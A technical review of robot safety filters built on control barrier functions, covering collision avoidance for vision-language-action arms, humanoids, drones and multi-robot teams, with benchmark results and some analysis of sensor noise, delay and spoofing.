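Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter extends AEGIS, which *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as the first barrier filter for a VLA. Hu and colleagues also created the SafeLIBERO benchmark, which adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 simulated tabletop tasks. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target object and another with it in the arm's path. Each version has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600.

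Before the arm moves, AEGIS gives a vision-language model the scene and the instruction and prompts it for the name of the obstacle the robot is most likely to hit, such as "red milk carton". A detector finds this object in the camera image, and a depth camera converts the object's pixels into points in space. AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre as probable noise, keeps the largest cluster of the rest and encloses it in the smallest possible ellipsoid. A fixed-size ellipsoid encloses the gripper.

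Two ellipsoids cannot touch if a flat plane separates them. Let n be a unit vector pointing roughly from the hazard to the gripper, p_g and p_o the centres of the gripper and hazard ellipsoids, and r_g(n) and r_o(n) the distances the ellipsoids extend from their centres along n. The gap in this direction is

h(n) = n·(p_g − p_o) − r_g(n) − r_o(n)

If h(n) is positive for at least one n, the ellipsoids are apart. The largest value of h(n) is then the true distance between them. The filter therefore treats n as an extra variable and turns it gradually as the arm moves.

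Suppose the centres are 20 cm apart, the gripper ellipsoid extends 12 cm toward the hazard and the hazard ellipsoid extends 4 cm toward the gripper, leaving a gap of 4 cm. With α = 10 per second, as in AEGIS, the filter lets the gripper approach at up to 0.4 m/s. This limit falls to 0.1 m/s when the gap is 1 cm. The filter models the arm as driftless, so it does not account for the time the arm needs to slow down.

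When the policy controlled both the position and the orientation of the gripper, AEGIS reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 82.9% to 31.1% and raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. When the policy controlled only the position, collisions fell from 81.3% to 22.1% and task success rose from 50.9% to 68.1%. One reason fewer collisions improve task success is that an obstacle the arm knocks over can hide the target.

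The proof that AEGIS prevents gripper collisions assumes that AEGIS has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to failures of these assumptions. The language model may name the wrong object, the detector may misplace the obstacle, or the software may discard too many depth points and make the ellipsoid too small. Parts of the arm outside the gripper ellipsoid can also hit something.

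### Five ellipsoids and a hazard that moves

Agarwal and Raghunathan keep this barrier and most of the perception but guard more of the arm. Three overlapping ellipsoids cover the forearm, and two more cover the wrist and gripper. Each ellipsoid adds one constraint to the same quadratic program. The elbow and upper arm remain unguarded.

The policy commands only the gripper, so the filter has to predict how the forearm will move. The simulated arm, a Franka Panda, has seven joints, one more than it needs to place the gripper in a given position and orientation, so its elbow can swing while the gripper stays still. The filter calculates the forearm's motion from the smallest joint velocities that would produce the commanded gripper motion, but the arm's controller may use different ones.

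The filter follows a moving hazard using *optical flow*, which tracks small image patches from one frame to the next. Every five control steps (0.25 s), it moves the ellipsoid according to the median displacement of the tracked points, assuming that the hazard stays at the same height and does not turn much. If the displacement is implausibly large or the image no longer resembles the hazard, the ellipsoid stays in place while the software searches nearby for the hazard. An update takes 3 ms on a laptop processor, and a new detection takes about 150 times as long.

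The barrier condition omits the hazard's velocity, which is 5 cm/s in the benchmark. If the hazard moves toward the gripper, the filter makes the gripper retreat only once h is negative, and then at 10|h| per second. The gripper matches the hazard's speed when h is −5 mm, so the ellipsoids overlap by 5 mm. The hazard's movement during the 0.25 s between updates can add another 12.5 mm. Both errors are smaller than the tracker's position error, which was almost 5 cm in one set of tests. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore claim no guarantee for moving hazards. If the program is infeasible, their software executes the nominal action.

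They compared their filter with AEGIS and OSCBF. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) presents OSCBF as a filter for robot arms in general. OSCBF covers the arm with 21 spheres and can filter the motor torques directly, so it accounts for the arm's inertia. It minimizes changes to the gripper's motion and the arm's posture, so that avoiding an obstacle causes no unnecessary movement. It can run 1,000 times a second with more than 400 constraints. However, it relaxes constraints when they conflict, and Morton and Pavone note that it has no guarantee once the motors have torque limits.

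### Collisions with moving hazards

The moving-hazard benchmark reuses scenes from SafeLIBERO, with 624 episodes for each of six hazard conditions. In the three "escape" conditions, the hazard travels 50, 150 or 300 mm and stops. In the other three, it shuttles back and forth over 300 mm, circles with a radius of 25 mm or stays still. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, followed by two measures of task success averaged over the six conditions.

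| Hazard motion | No filter | OSCBF | AEGIS | Five ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 83.49 | 57.85 | 22.76 | 21.15 |
| Circle, 25 mm | 78.85 | 59.94 | 38.14 | 33.65 |
| Escape, 50 mm | 72.76 | 57.69 | 42.47 | 25.32 |
| Escape, 150 mm | 53.04 | 41.83 | 40.22 | 24.52 |
| Escape, 300 mm | 45.99 | 31.73 | 29.17 | 22.44 |
| Shuttle, 300 mm | 59.62 | 44.71 | 41.67 | 36.54 |
| **Mean collisions** | 65.62 | 48.96 | 35.74 | 27.27 |
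| Mean task success | 62.93 | 65.17 | 62.55 | 61.38 |
| Mean success without collision | 29.35 | 41.88 | 44.90 | 50.43 |

The new filter prevented 58% of collisions, with no significant change in task success. It changed the nominal action on about a quarter of steps. Its advantage over AEGIS was small for a stationary hazard and largest for the 50 mm and 150 mm escapes, where AEGIS still avoided the position the hazard had left. Without a filter, the collision rate was lowest in the 300 mm escape, probably because the hazard often moved out of the arm's way.

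We can conclude little about filtering torques from OSCBF's weak result, because its spheres do not reach the ends of the open fingertips, while the ellipsoids of the other two filters enclose the gripper with extra space around it. When Agarwal and Raghunathan enclosed the hazard in a sphere instead of a closely fitted ellipsoid, OSCBF's collision rate in the 300 mm escape fell from 31.7% to 25.8%, which was not significantly different from the new filter's 22.4%. A loose shape acts as a margin, so unintended margins may account for much of the difference between these filters.

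### What counts as a collision

SafeLIBERO's software records a collision when the hazard moves more than 1 mm, summed over the three axes, from where it should be. For a moving hazard, Agarwal and Raghunathan measure this from its latest commanded position. The test catches very light touches, but it also counts disturbances in which the robot never touches the hazard, so they also recorded contacts between the robot and the hazard. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

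| Filter | All collisions (%) | With robot contact (%) | Without robot contact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.62 | 53.85 | 11.77 |
| OSCBF | 48.96 | 31.86 | 17.10 |
| AEGIS | 35.74 | 23.61 | 12.13 |
| Five ellipsoids | 27.27 | 13.17 | 14.10 |

The new filter prevented about three quarters of the collisions in which the robot touched the hazard. Disturbances of the hazard without such contact were about as common with the filter as without it, and they account for more than half of the collisions that remain with the filter. The filter constrains only the distance between the robot and the hazard, so it cannot directly prevent these disturbances. Agarwal and Raghunathan do not say what caused them. The arm could have pushed another object into the hazard, or it could have hit the hazard with something in the gripper, since the five ellipsoids model the shape of the robot but not of its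 load.

The remaining collisions were also milder. On the original benchmark with stationary hazards, the median displacement in a collision fell from 148 mm to 33 mm.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLPSA* that the simulator computes contact using simplified shapes that can extend beyond the visible objects, so it can record a collision across a visible gap. They found real overlap in 89% of the collisions recorded without their filter but only 41% of those recorded with it.

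### Why exact information does not prevent every collision

To find out how much perception errors reduced protection, Agarwal and Raghunathan varied the information available to the filter in the 300 mm escape.

| Information about the hazard | Collisions (%) | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99 | 67.63 |
| Detected once, then frozen | 30.29 | 58.81 |
| Detected repeatedly | 30.13 | 58.97 |
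| Detected once, moved by optical flow | 22.44 | 64.58 |
| Detected once, true motion | 20.19 | 68.59 |
| Exact shape, true motion | 18.43 | 65.87 |

Replacing optical flow with the true motion lowers the collision rate by about two percentage points, and replacing the detected shape with the exact one lowers it by about two more. The remaining 18.4% corresponds to 115 of the 140 episodes in which the deployed filter had a collision. (The frozen and repeatedly detected versions also used a less accurate description of the hazard, so their higher rates do not come from tracking alone.)

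Repeated detection failed because the software rejected any new position more than 5 cm from the last one it had accepted. In 440 of the 624 episodes, it never accepted an update. For a stationary hazard, repeated detection raised the collision rate by 8.8 percentage points because the fitted shape changed each time. With optical flow, the collision rate stayed between 22.8% and 24.8% whether the filter updated the position every step or every 20 steps, and rose to 30.0% only when it waited 80 steps.

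An average collision rate can also hide a complete failure of perception. In six of the 624 episodes, the language model gave the hazard the same plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate was 22.44%, the same as when Agarwal and Raghunathan supplied the correct description. If the language model always misnamed a user's glass, the filter would not protect that glass, however low the average collision rate was.

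None of this explains the 18.4% collision rate that remains with exact information. Unguarded parts of the arm are a more likely cause than the hazard's motion, which is probably not the main one because the filter with exact information still had collisions in 14.4% of episodes on the benchmark with stationary hazards. Under the same conditions, a version that guarded only the gripper had collisions in 21.9% of episodes, so adding the wrist and forearm prevented about a third of them. With hazards detected from camera images, the same change reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%. The elbow, the upper arm and any object in the gripper were still unguarded.

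The approximate prediction of forearm motion may also contribute to the remaining collisions, and so may the steps where the program was infeasible and the arm executed the nominal action. Agarwal and Raghunathan's software logs those steps, but they do not report how many there were. Counting the collisions that followed an infeasible step would show how many a safe fallback, such as the roundabout filter's braking manoeuvre, might have prevented.

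### Guarding the whole arm and the object it holds

Work on two other filters suggests that the held object matters a great deal. In *WBAG*, Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) model every moving link of the arm and add the held object to the protected shape after a grasp. They ran the SafeLIBERO tasks with a different criterion, counting an episode as unsafe if any object unrelated to the task moved more than 10 mm.

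| Protected shape | Unsafe episodes (%) | Success without collision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 78.75 | 19.00 |
| Gripper ellipsoid, one obstacle (AEGIS) | 29.13 | 51.06 |
| Gripper ellipsoid, all obstacles | 17.25 | 46.25 |
| Fitted gripper shape and held object | 31.60 | 46.96 |
| Whole arm without held object | 22.50 | 46.31 |
| Whole arm and held object | 2.62 | 59.38 |

Guarding both the whole arm and the held object prevented nearly all collisions, while leaving out either allowed many. The loose gripper ellipsoid was safer than the closely fitted shape, even though the fitted shape also covered the held object. This is consistent with the OSCBF result, where a looser shape around the hazard reduced collisions.

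Adding the held object creates a new theoretical problem because the safe set changes at the moment of the grasp. A state that was safe for the arm alone may be unsafe once the gripper holds a carton. Zhen and colleagues prove forward invariance before and after the grasp but not across it. Their simulator also gave every filter the identities of the objects the task required the robot to touch, so wrong-object errors of this kind could not occur.

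Wilkinson and colleagues construct their barrier by solving Poisson's equation, which also gives the steady temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls stay at zero degrees. The solution is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in the free space. The filter enforces the barrier condition at points spread over the arm and the held object, and enlarges the obstacles to account for the gaps between these points.

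On SafeLIBERO, this filter reduced the collision rate from 76.9% to 8.8%. Without the points on the held object, the rate was 23.3%, not far below the 27.0% measured for AEGIS in the same paper. The paper attributes the remaining collisions to obstacles the cameras did not capture, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and a simulation effect in which contact with an object's invisible outer shape disturbs the arm's motion. On a real Franka arm, the filter avoided clutter, a ball and a person who repeatedly reached into the workspace, but the paper gives no failure counts for these demonstrations.

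### Reading the target from the policy's attention

AEGIS and the five-ellipsoid filter guard against one named hazard. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies the object the arm is reaching for and treats everything else as an obstacle. It finds this target from the policy's *attention*, the weights with which the network combines information from different parts of its input. One small component of π0.5, called an attention head, consistently gives high weight to the part of the image containing the target. Reading these weights takes less than a millisecond.

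At every control step, the filter adds up the recent attention on each object, divides by the object's area in the image and exempts the highest-scoring object from the constraints. If no object scores clearly higher than the others, the filter treats all of them as obstacles. A separate network tracks the objects' positions. The robot makes an emergency stop if no safe action exists. Like AEGIS, the filter protects only the gripper from collisions.

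Park and colleagues added a version of SafeLIBERO in which the obstacle moves to a new position over 1.5 s and then stops. For comparison, they used a filter that received the obstacle's exact starting position from the simulator but never updated it. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, averaged over four groups of tasks.

| Obstacle | No filter | Starting position only | Attention-guided |
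|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target | 87.6 | 17.8 | 23.6 |
| In the arm's path | 77.0 | 23.9 | 31.3 |
| Moving | 76.3 | 70.8 | 26.9 |

With stationary obstacles, the attention-guided filter did somewhat worse than the filter with exact starting positions. When the obstacles moved, the attention-guided filter performed about as well as before, but the filter with exact starting positions was nearly useless. Park and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to unguarded parts of the arm, errors in the estimated shapes and positions, and differences between the commanded and actual motion.

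Relying on the policy's attention also lets one mistake affect both the policy and the filter. If the policy misidentifies the hazard as its target, its attention may settle on the hazard, and the filter would then remove the constraint that keeps the arm from hitting it. Attention on the target does seem to be weaker in episodes where the policy fails. Park and colleagues compared early attention on the target in successful and failed episodes, using 80 episodes of long tasks. When a random success was paired with a random failure, attention was stronger in the success 89% of the time.

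### Safe but unfinished tasks

When a filter prevents a collision, the arm may still fail to finish its task. On the benchmark with stationary hazards, a five-ellipsoid filter without optical flow reduced collisions by 58 percentage points. The share of episodes in which the arm succeeded without a collision rose by 38 points, and the share in which it avoided the hazard but failed the task rose by 20, from 1.5% to 21.9%.

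Hu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, such as high above the table, where the policy behaves erratically and may not return. Wilkinson and colleagues also saw that after the filter forced the arm off its path, the policy tried to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

One remedy is to correct the actions while the policy is still generating them. π0.5 produces a sequence of ten actions by refining random noise in ten rounds. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a method that predicts the gripper's path after each round. If any point on the path violates the barrier condition, the method makes the smallest correction that fixes it and lets the policy continue from the corrected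 sequence. The policy can then adapt its later actions to the detour.

Their method had collisions in 17.2% of SafeLIBERO episodes, compared with 22.1% for AEGIS, and raised task success from 68.1% to 81.6%. In the longest tasks, success rose from 43.8% to 76.8%. However, their method received obstacle positions from the simulator, while the AEGIS figures match those Hu and colleagues obtained with cameras. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better information about the obstacles.

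The training data can also include more of the positions into which a filter might push the arm. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected demonstrations of the same task along different paths, such as curving left or right, without increasing the total number of demonstrations. They prove that this brings the training data closer to the states the filtered robot visits, if the new demonstrations are closer to those states than the usual ones. An engineer cannot check this condition in advance, because the states depend on the filter, the policy and the scene. On a real Franka arm with a barrier filter, policies trained on the varied demonstrations completed the task safely in up to 90% of runs, compared with 0% for the ordinary policies.

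Agarwal and Raghunathan tested their filter on a physical SO-101 arm with a bottle or box in its way. They ran four episodes of each of four tasks with the filter, and the same number without it. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 filtered episodes and 11 of 16 unfiltered ones. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the episodes are independent. The arm completed the task in 11 filtered episodes and 13 unfiltered ones. With so few episodes, the true contact rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%. A person moved the hazard by hand, so its path varied between episodes.

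## A humanoid with crowded surroundings and corrupted sensing

The five ellipsoids on Agarwal and Raghunathan's robot arm guard against a single hazard. A humanoid has two arms, a torso and a moving base, any of which can hit a nearby obstacle. *SPARK* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares safety filters on the Unitree G1 humanoid, mostly in simulation. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026) makes one SPARK task harder by adding obstacles and corrupting the distances the filters receive. With a barrier filter and five obstacles, the robot never touched an obstacle, but with 30 obstacles it was in collision for 106 time steps.

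### Five ways to correct an action

SPARK covers the robot's arms and torso with 19 spheres and represents each obstacle as another sphere. With 50 obstacles, the filter checks 950 distances to obstacles and 29 between parts of the robot's own body. The legs have no spheres, so the benchmark cannot detect leg collisions.

The benchmark compares five kinds of filter:

- A *potential field* finds the point on the robot closest to an obstacle and, once it is too close, adds a velocity that pushes it away.
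- The *sliding-mode algorithm* considers only the most unsafe constraint and, once h reaches zero, pushes the action strongly in the direction that raises h.
- The *safe-set algorithm* solves a quadratic program that makes h rise at a fixed rate or faster, but only when h is zero or negative.
- The *CBF* filter enforces the usual barrier condition at every step.
- The *sublevel safe-set algorithm* enforces the same condition as the CBF filter, but only when h is zero or negative.

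Only the CBF filter slows the robot before it reaches the boundary of the safe set. The other four need a boundary some distance from the obstacle so they have room to react.

Sun and colleagues tuned each filter separately for each task, then measured how often the robot reached its goals within 200 steps without a collision. The table gives these success rates in percent for four of the eight tasks. In the first three, the robot has to move its base and both hands to their goals. In the last, its base is fixed.

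| Filter | 10 static obstacles | 50 static obstacles | 50 moving obstacles | Fixed base, 50 moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 100 | 93 | 85 | 48 |
| Sublevel safe set | 100 | 93 | 85 | 80 |
| Safe set | 97 | 93 | 78 | 82 |
| Sliding mode | 97 | 63 | 47 | 95 |
| Potential field | 95 | 57 | 57 | 42 |

The sliding-mode filter did poorly in crowds when the whole robot moved, probably because a correction for one obstacle can push the robot into another. With a fixed base, it did best, succeeding in twice as many runs as the CBF filter. A run can fail because the robot collided or because it ran out of time, so the table does not give collision rates. SPARK assumes that the robot can follow any velocity command immediately, so its results do not show the braking problems that Kim found in robots with inertia.

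### More obstacles and a different order

Ghosh and colleagues used a task with static obstacles and goals for the whole body. They counted the time steps on which any part of the robot overlapped an obstacle.

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Safe set | 166 | 314 | 294 |
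| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |

Four filters tied for first place with five obstacles, the CBF filter was clearly best with 15, and the sliding-mode filter was slightly ahead with 30. Three of the five filters had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15. More obstacles should not make a robot safer, so these differences probably depend on where the obstacles happened to be. One long contact can also account for most of a filter's collision steps.

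Ghosh and colleagues did few runs because a single run could take several hours. They used three random seeds for their baseline comparison and do not say how many they used for the crowding test. Even three runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63% of episodes. They also report no run without a filter, so we cannot calculate what share of collisions each filter prevented. The solver repeatedly failed to find a solution, but they did not count how often. Some collisions may therefore come from conflicting constraints, as when a robot is caught between two approaching obstacles.

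The results agree with SPARK's finding that potential fields do badly in crowds, but differ on the sliding-mode filter. It performed about as well as the CBF filter with 30 static obstacles here, but much worse with 50 in SPARK. The two studies measured different things, and Ghosh and colleagues do not report how they tuned the filters. Sun and colleagues also tested only layouts they had judged feasible, whereas some collisions in the stress test may have been unavoidable.

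### Noisy and outdated distances

In two further tests, Ghosh and colleagues corrupted the distances between the robot and the obstacles before the filter received them. The first added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 to 10 cm. Collisions rose sharply with the potential field and moderately with the sliding-mode filter, but changed little with the CBF and sublevel safe-set filters. The safe-set algorithm, which had collisions even among five obstacles, did comparatively well with noise added.

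This noise can make a filter more cautious. If every distance has its own random error, some readings will be too short, and a filter with a constraint for every pair of spheres responds to the shortest. For ten obstacles at the same true distance, and errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the shortest reading is on average 7.7 cm too short. A sensor that overestimated every distance would make the filter less cautious, but the stress test did not include this case.

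The second test supplied distances up to 10 simulation steps old. The filters' collision counts differed less than they had with noise. The potential field, which had been worst in the densest crowd, had the fewest collision steps, and the safe-set algorithm had the most at the longest delay.

Suppose a robot approaches an obstacle at 1 m/s and its distance reading is 0.1 s old. The robot then has 10 cm less clearance than the reading indicates, or 20 cm less if the obstacle is also moving toward it at 1 m/s.

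A barrier with a low α can tolerate some delay. In the wall example from the first section, the filter limits the robot's speed to α times the measured distance. If the robot starts from rest, it never touches the wall as long as α times the delay is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. For a delay of 0.1 s, α can be up to 3.7 per second. With the same delay and α = 5 per second, a robot that starts 0.5 m away with a nominal speed of 2 m/s hits the wall after about 0.3 s, at 0.4 m/s.

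The designer can subtract the lost clearance as a margin, or the filter can predict the current state from the old reading and the commands sent since. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* points out that without such a remedy, corrections come late and are then too large, so they can exceed the actuator limits and make the program infeasible.

Prediction becomes less reliable as the delay grows. In *Where to Put Safety?*, Beger, Chen and Hirche (2026) simulated a three-joint arm whose planner ran on a remote computer. They put the barrier condition either in the planner, which had to predict the arm's current state, or in a local filter with current measurements. With the barrier in the planner, the share of safe runs fell from 92% to 72% when the delay rose from 0.15 s to 0.3 s. The share was 64% when up to 0.05 s of the longer delay was unpredictable.

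The local filter kept the arm safe in 96% to 100% of runs, but it reacted late and typically let the arm come within 0.03 mm of the safety boundary, which lay 5 mm outside the obstacle. Using both barriers kept the arm safe in all 200 runs and gave smoother motion than the local filter alone.

### Turning an error limit into a tighter condition

A *measurement-robust barrier* allows for errors in the estimated state. The designer assumes that the estimate x̂ is never further than ε from the true state x, and tightens the condition enough to cover every state within that distance. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use the condition

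∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

Both a and b are proportional to ε. The term a covers the error in h and in the drift, while b‖u‖ covers the error in the action's effect and so grows with the size of the action.

For the robot at the wall, an action has the same effect everywhere, so b = 0 and a = αε. The speed limit is then α × (measured distance − ε). In the first section, the robot hit the wall because its sensor overstated the distance by 0.2 m. With ε = 0.2 m, the filter would subtract this error and the robot would never touch the wall. Even if the sensor were accurate, though, the filter would keep the robot at least 0.2 m away.

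At a round obstacle, an error in position also changes which direction leads away from it. For a single integrator and an obstacle of radius r, this gives b = ε/r. Suppose r is 0.25 m, α is 1 per second and the robot's estimated position is 5 cm from the obstacle. To satisfy the condition, the robot must retreat at a speed s for which

s(1 − ε/r) ≥ α(ε − 0.05)

With ε = 0.1 m, the slowest admissible retreat is 0.08 m/s. With ε = 0.2 m, it is 0.75 m/s, which may be faster than the robot can retreat. With ε = 0.25 m, the left side is zero at any speed, so the admissible set is empty.

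Part of the problem is the formula, which uses the worst case for each term separately. In this example, backing straight away from the obstacle would still increase the true clearance. But if the error is so large that the robot could be on either side of the obstacle, no single direction is safe for every possible position.

Other methods try to avoid the empty set. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) tightens the condition by an amount the designer sets in advance. This keeps the original safe set invariant only for small errors, and setting the amount too high makes the action swing widely in response to tiny changes in the state. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for both state errors and actuator limits by subtracting an error allowance at each moment of a predicted backup manoeuvre.

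*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) assumes the worst possible state only for the part of the condition that does not depend on the action. The filter calculates the action's effect at the estimated state, so it can commit to one way around the obstacle. The action could affect the true state differently, but the filter can check for this after solving the program. If the check passes at every step, the safety guarantee holds.

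Each filter was tested in 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights toward an obstacle with a 0.25 m radius. Each flight had a random error that stayed constant during the flight. The table gives the percentage of flights that violated a safety constraint.

| Filter | Position error up to 0.1 m | Up to 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 81.9 |
| Ordinary CBF | 0.1 | 17.7 |
| Three earlier filters with added robustness terms | 0 | 3.8 to 15.7 |
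| Safe for every possible state | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case for the drift only | 0 | 0 |
| Learned margin | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary barrier handled small errors well but failed in more than a sixth of flights with large ones. The unfiltered rate fell because a drone aiming straight at the obstacle sometimes missed it by accident. The filter that required safety for every possible state prevented all violations, but 2% to 3% of its flights did not reach the goal in time. It also took 45 ms per step, compared with 2.3 ms for the new filter.

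In the last row, a neural network supplies the margin. This version takes only 0.6 ms per step but has no guarantee. Rober and colleagues tested it on a four-legged Unitree Go2 that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%. They also shifted its estimated position sideways by 15 cm. The robot entered an obstacle's keep-out zone in three of ten trials with an ordinary barrier and in none of ten with the learned margin. A difference this small could be due to chance, and ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

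All these methods need a limit on the error. No such limit exists when the cameras miss an object or, as happened with the robot arm, the software mistakes a hazard for another object.

### Deliberate interference with sensors

Random errors partly cancel out over many steps, but someone who interferes with a sensor can keep the error in the most harmful direction. The probability bounds for walking robots do not cover this case because they rely on the assumption that errors average to zero. Attack-resilient filters are instead designed to keep the robot safe in every state that is possible under an assumed limit on the interference.

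Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, assume that only a limited number of readings are corrupted. A corrupted reading can have any value, but the errors in all the others stay below a known bound. Their drone has eight readings, two for each coordinate of its horizontal position and velocity, and at most one is corrupted. The filter leaves out each reading in turn and checks whether the other seven fit the drone's recent motion. If they do, it adds the position and velocity they imply to a list of possible states. The action must satisfy the barrier condition for every state on the list.

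This does not always reveal which reading is wrong. If one position reading has a constant offset, both it and the correct one fit the drone's motion, so the filter has to keep both possible positions safe. In a test flight, this made the drone turn back early on one side. If the two positions are near opposite boundaries, the constraints can conflict. The guarantee assumes this never happens. If the program is infeasible, the software commands zero velocity.

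Tan and colleagues tested whether a real drone stayed inside a 6 m square under four kinds of interference. The drone left the square under three of them with an ordinary barrier filter, but with the secure filter it returned to the square and stayed there in all four. These tests are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the second set of readings was copied from the first rather than taken from independent sensors. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the theory from linear models to general nonlinear ones.

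When a neural network estimates the state from camera images, a small change to an image can cause a large error. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) assumes a limit on how much interference can change each sensor value. Verification software then calculates a range that is certain to contain the true state, and a reachability filter chooses an action for the whole range. In a simulation with runway images, interference made a taxiing aircraft leave the runway without the filter, but the aircraft stayed on the runway with it. All 100,000 sampled paths consistent with the corrupted images also stayed on the runway.

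Deliberate interference usually causes larger errors than noise, so the admissible set is more likely to be empty. In a one-dimensional test, raising the interference limit from 0.1 to 0.2 left the measurement-robust barrier with no solution, while GUARDIAN kept the system safe. GUARDIAN's proof assumes that one direction of control is safe for every possible state, as when an aircraft near the left edge of a runway steers right. This assumption fails at a round obstacle. In later simulations by Rober, Jia and How, GUARDIAN often could not choose which side to pass on, so some robots stalled and others collided.

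## Robot teams trained with a filter and run without it

All the filters described so far run for as long as the machine does. If training with a filter taught a policy to propose only actions that the filter would accept, an engineer could remove the filter afterwards without raising the collision rate. The fine-tuned vehicle policies of Xu and colleagues came close, with 0.04 collisions per km when driving unfiltered. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated teams of up to three robots that had no collisions in 1,800 unfiltered episodes. Some collisions occurred in larger teams and on real drones.

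### What removing the filter saves

A filter for a whole team needs a constraint for every pair of robots, which means 3 constraints for three robots and 190 for twenty. If one computer solves the optimization problem for the whole team, every robot must send its state and nominal action to that computer at each step. Gadipudi and colleagues measured 0.3 ms per solution for three robots and 16.9 ms for twenty. The time for twenty robots is about a third of their 50 ms control period and excludes communication time. Their policy took 0.6 ms per robot at every team size, because each robot runs its own copy and uses only what it senses nearby.

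A filter can also need little computation, which weakens the case for removing it. The roundabout filter divides each constraint between two cars and needs no central program. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the optimisation with a neural network that outputs the corrected action directly. The network has no formal guarantee, but it ran 18 times as fast as a search through 1,025 sampled actions. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, it raised the share of safe walks from 80.4% to 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered *return*, the total reward in an episode.

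### A theorem in favour of keeping the filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not limit how well a policy can perform in the long run, contrary to a common objection to filters.

Let Ω be the largest set of states in which some controller can keep the machine safe forever, and call an action safe if it is certain to lead to a state in Ω. A *perfect filter* replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. Suppose a policy is trained behind a perfect filter, starting each episode in Ω, and its return comes within ε of the highest possible with the filter on. If the same filter stays on after training, the policy's return is within ε of the highest that any safe policy can achieve.

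The highest return any policy can earn with the filter equals the highest return a safe policy can earn without it. Any policy acts safely with the filter, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter does not change, so it earns the same return with or without the filter.

The theorem gives no guarantee once the filter is off. Because of action aliasing, an unsafe proposal gets the same reward as the safe action that replaces it, so a robot whose filter always stops it at the wall may learn to drive at the wall at full speed.

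Most barrier filters are also imperfect in this sense, because they slow the machine earlier than necessary and so change some safe actions. A filter using the discrete barrier condition would be perfect with η = 1 and the largest possible safe set. A smaller η or a smaller set may reduce the return.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two learned filters. The first checked each action by simulating a fallback manoeuvre that had to bring the car to a stop, and it allowed no violations during training in five runs on each of two tasks. The second used only a learned safety value and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred in training without a filter. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one.

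Adding a filter only after training works less well than training with it. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy without the filter and then switched it on, the policy's average return on a simulated car task was 9.0, and 98.4% of episodes were safe. A policy trained with the filter had an average return of 19.2, and 100% of its episodes were safe.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to games between two players who both use perfect filters. The experiments used simulated four-legged robots that raced to each other's end of a small field. Adding a learned filter to policies trained without one raised the share of safe games by up to 22 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7 points. Policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games, while no other method won more than 56%. In a version with one attacker and one defender,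 adding the filter after training reduced the best competing method's win rate from 68% to 46%. The learned filter was far from perfect, since even the policies trained and run with it broke a safety rule in 10% to 12% of games.

### Where the filter sits during training

A policy that will later run without the filter has to learn from the filter's corrections, and how well it does so depends partly on how the training algorithm treats the filter. Markgraf and colleagues compare two arrangements. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, so the algorithm learns only from the consequences of the policy's nominal actions. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, so the algorithm calculates how a change in the nominal action would change the filtered one.

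They prove that the highest achievable return is the same in both arrangements. For some algorithms with randomised policies, such as A2C, every training update is also the same. The arrangements differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3.

Suppose a filter limits a robot's velocity toward a wall, u_x, to 0.5 m/s and leaves its sideways velocity, u_y, unchanged. If the policy proposes u_x = 2, the filtered action is (0.5, u_y). A small change in u_x does not change the filtered action, so the gradient through the filter is zero in that direction and provides no signal for reducing u_x. With the filter in the environment, errors in the critic can still produce a nonzero gradient. With TD3, placing the filter in the policy gave clearly worse results on three of four tasks, and several runs did not converge.

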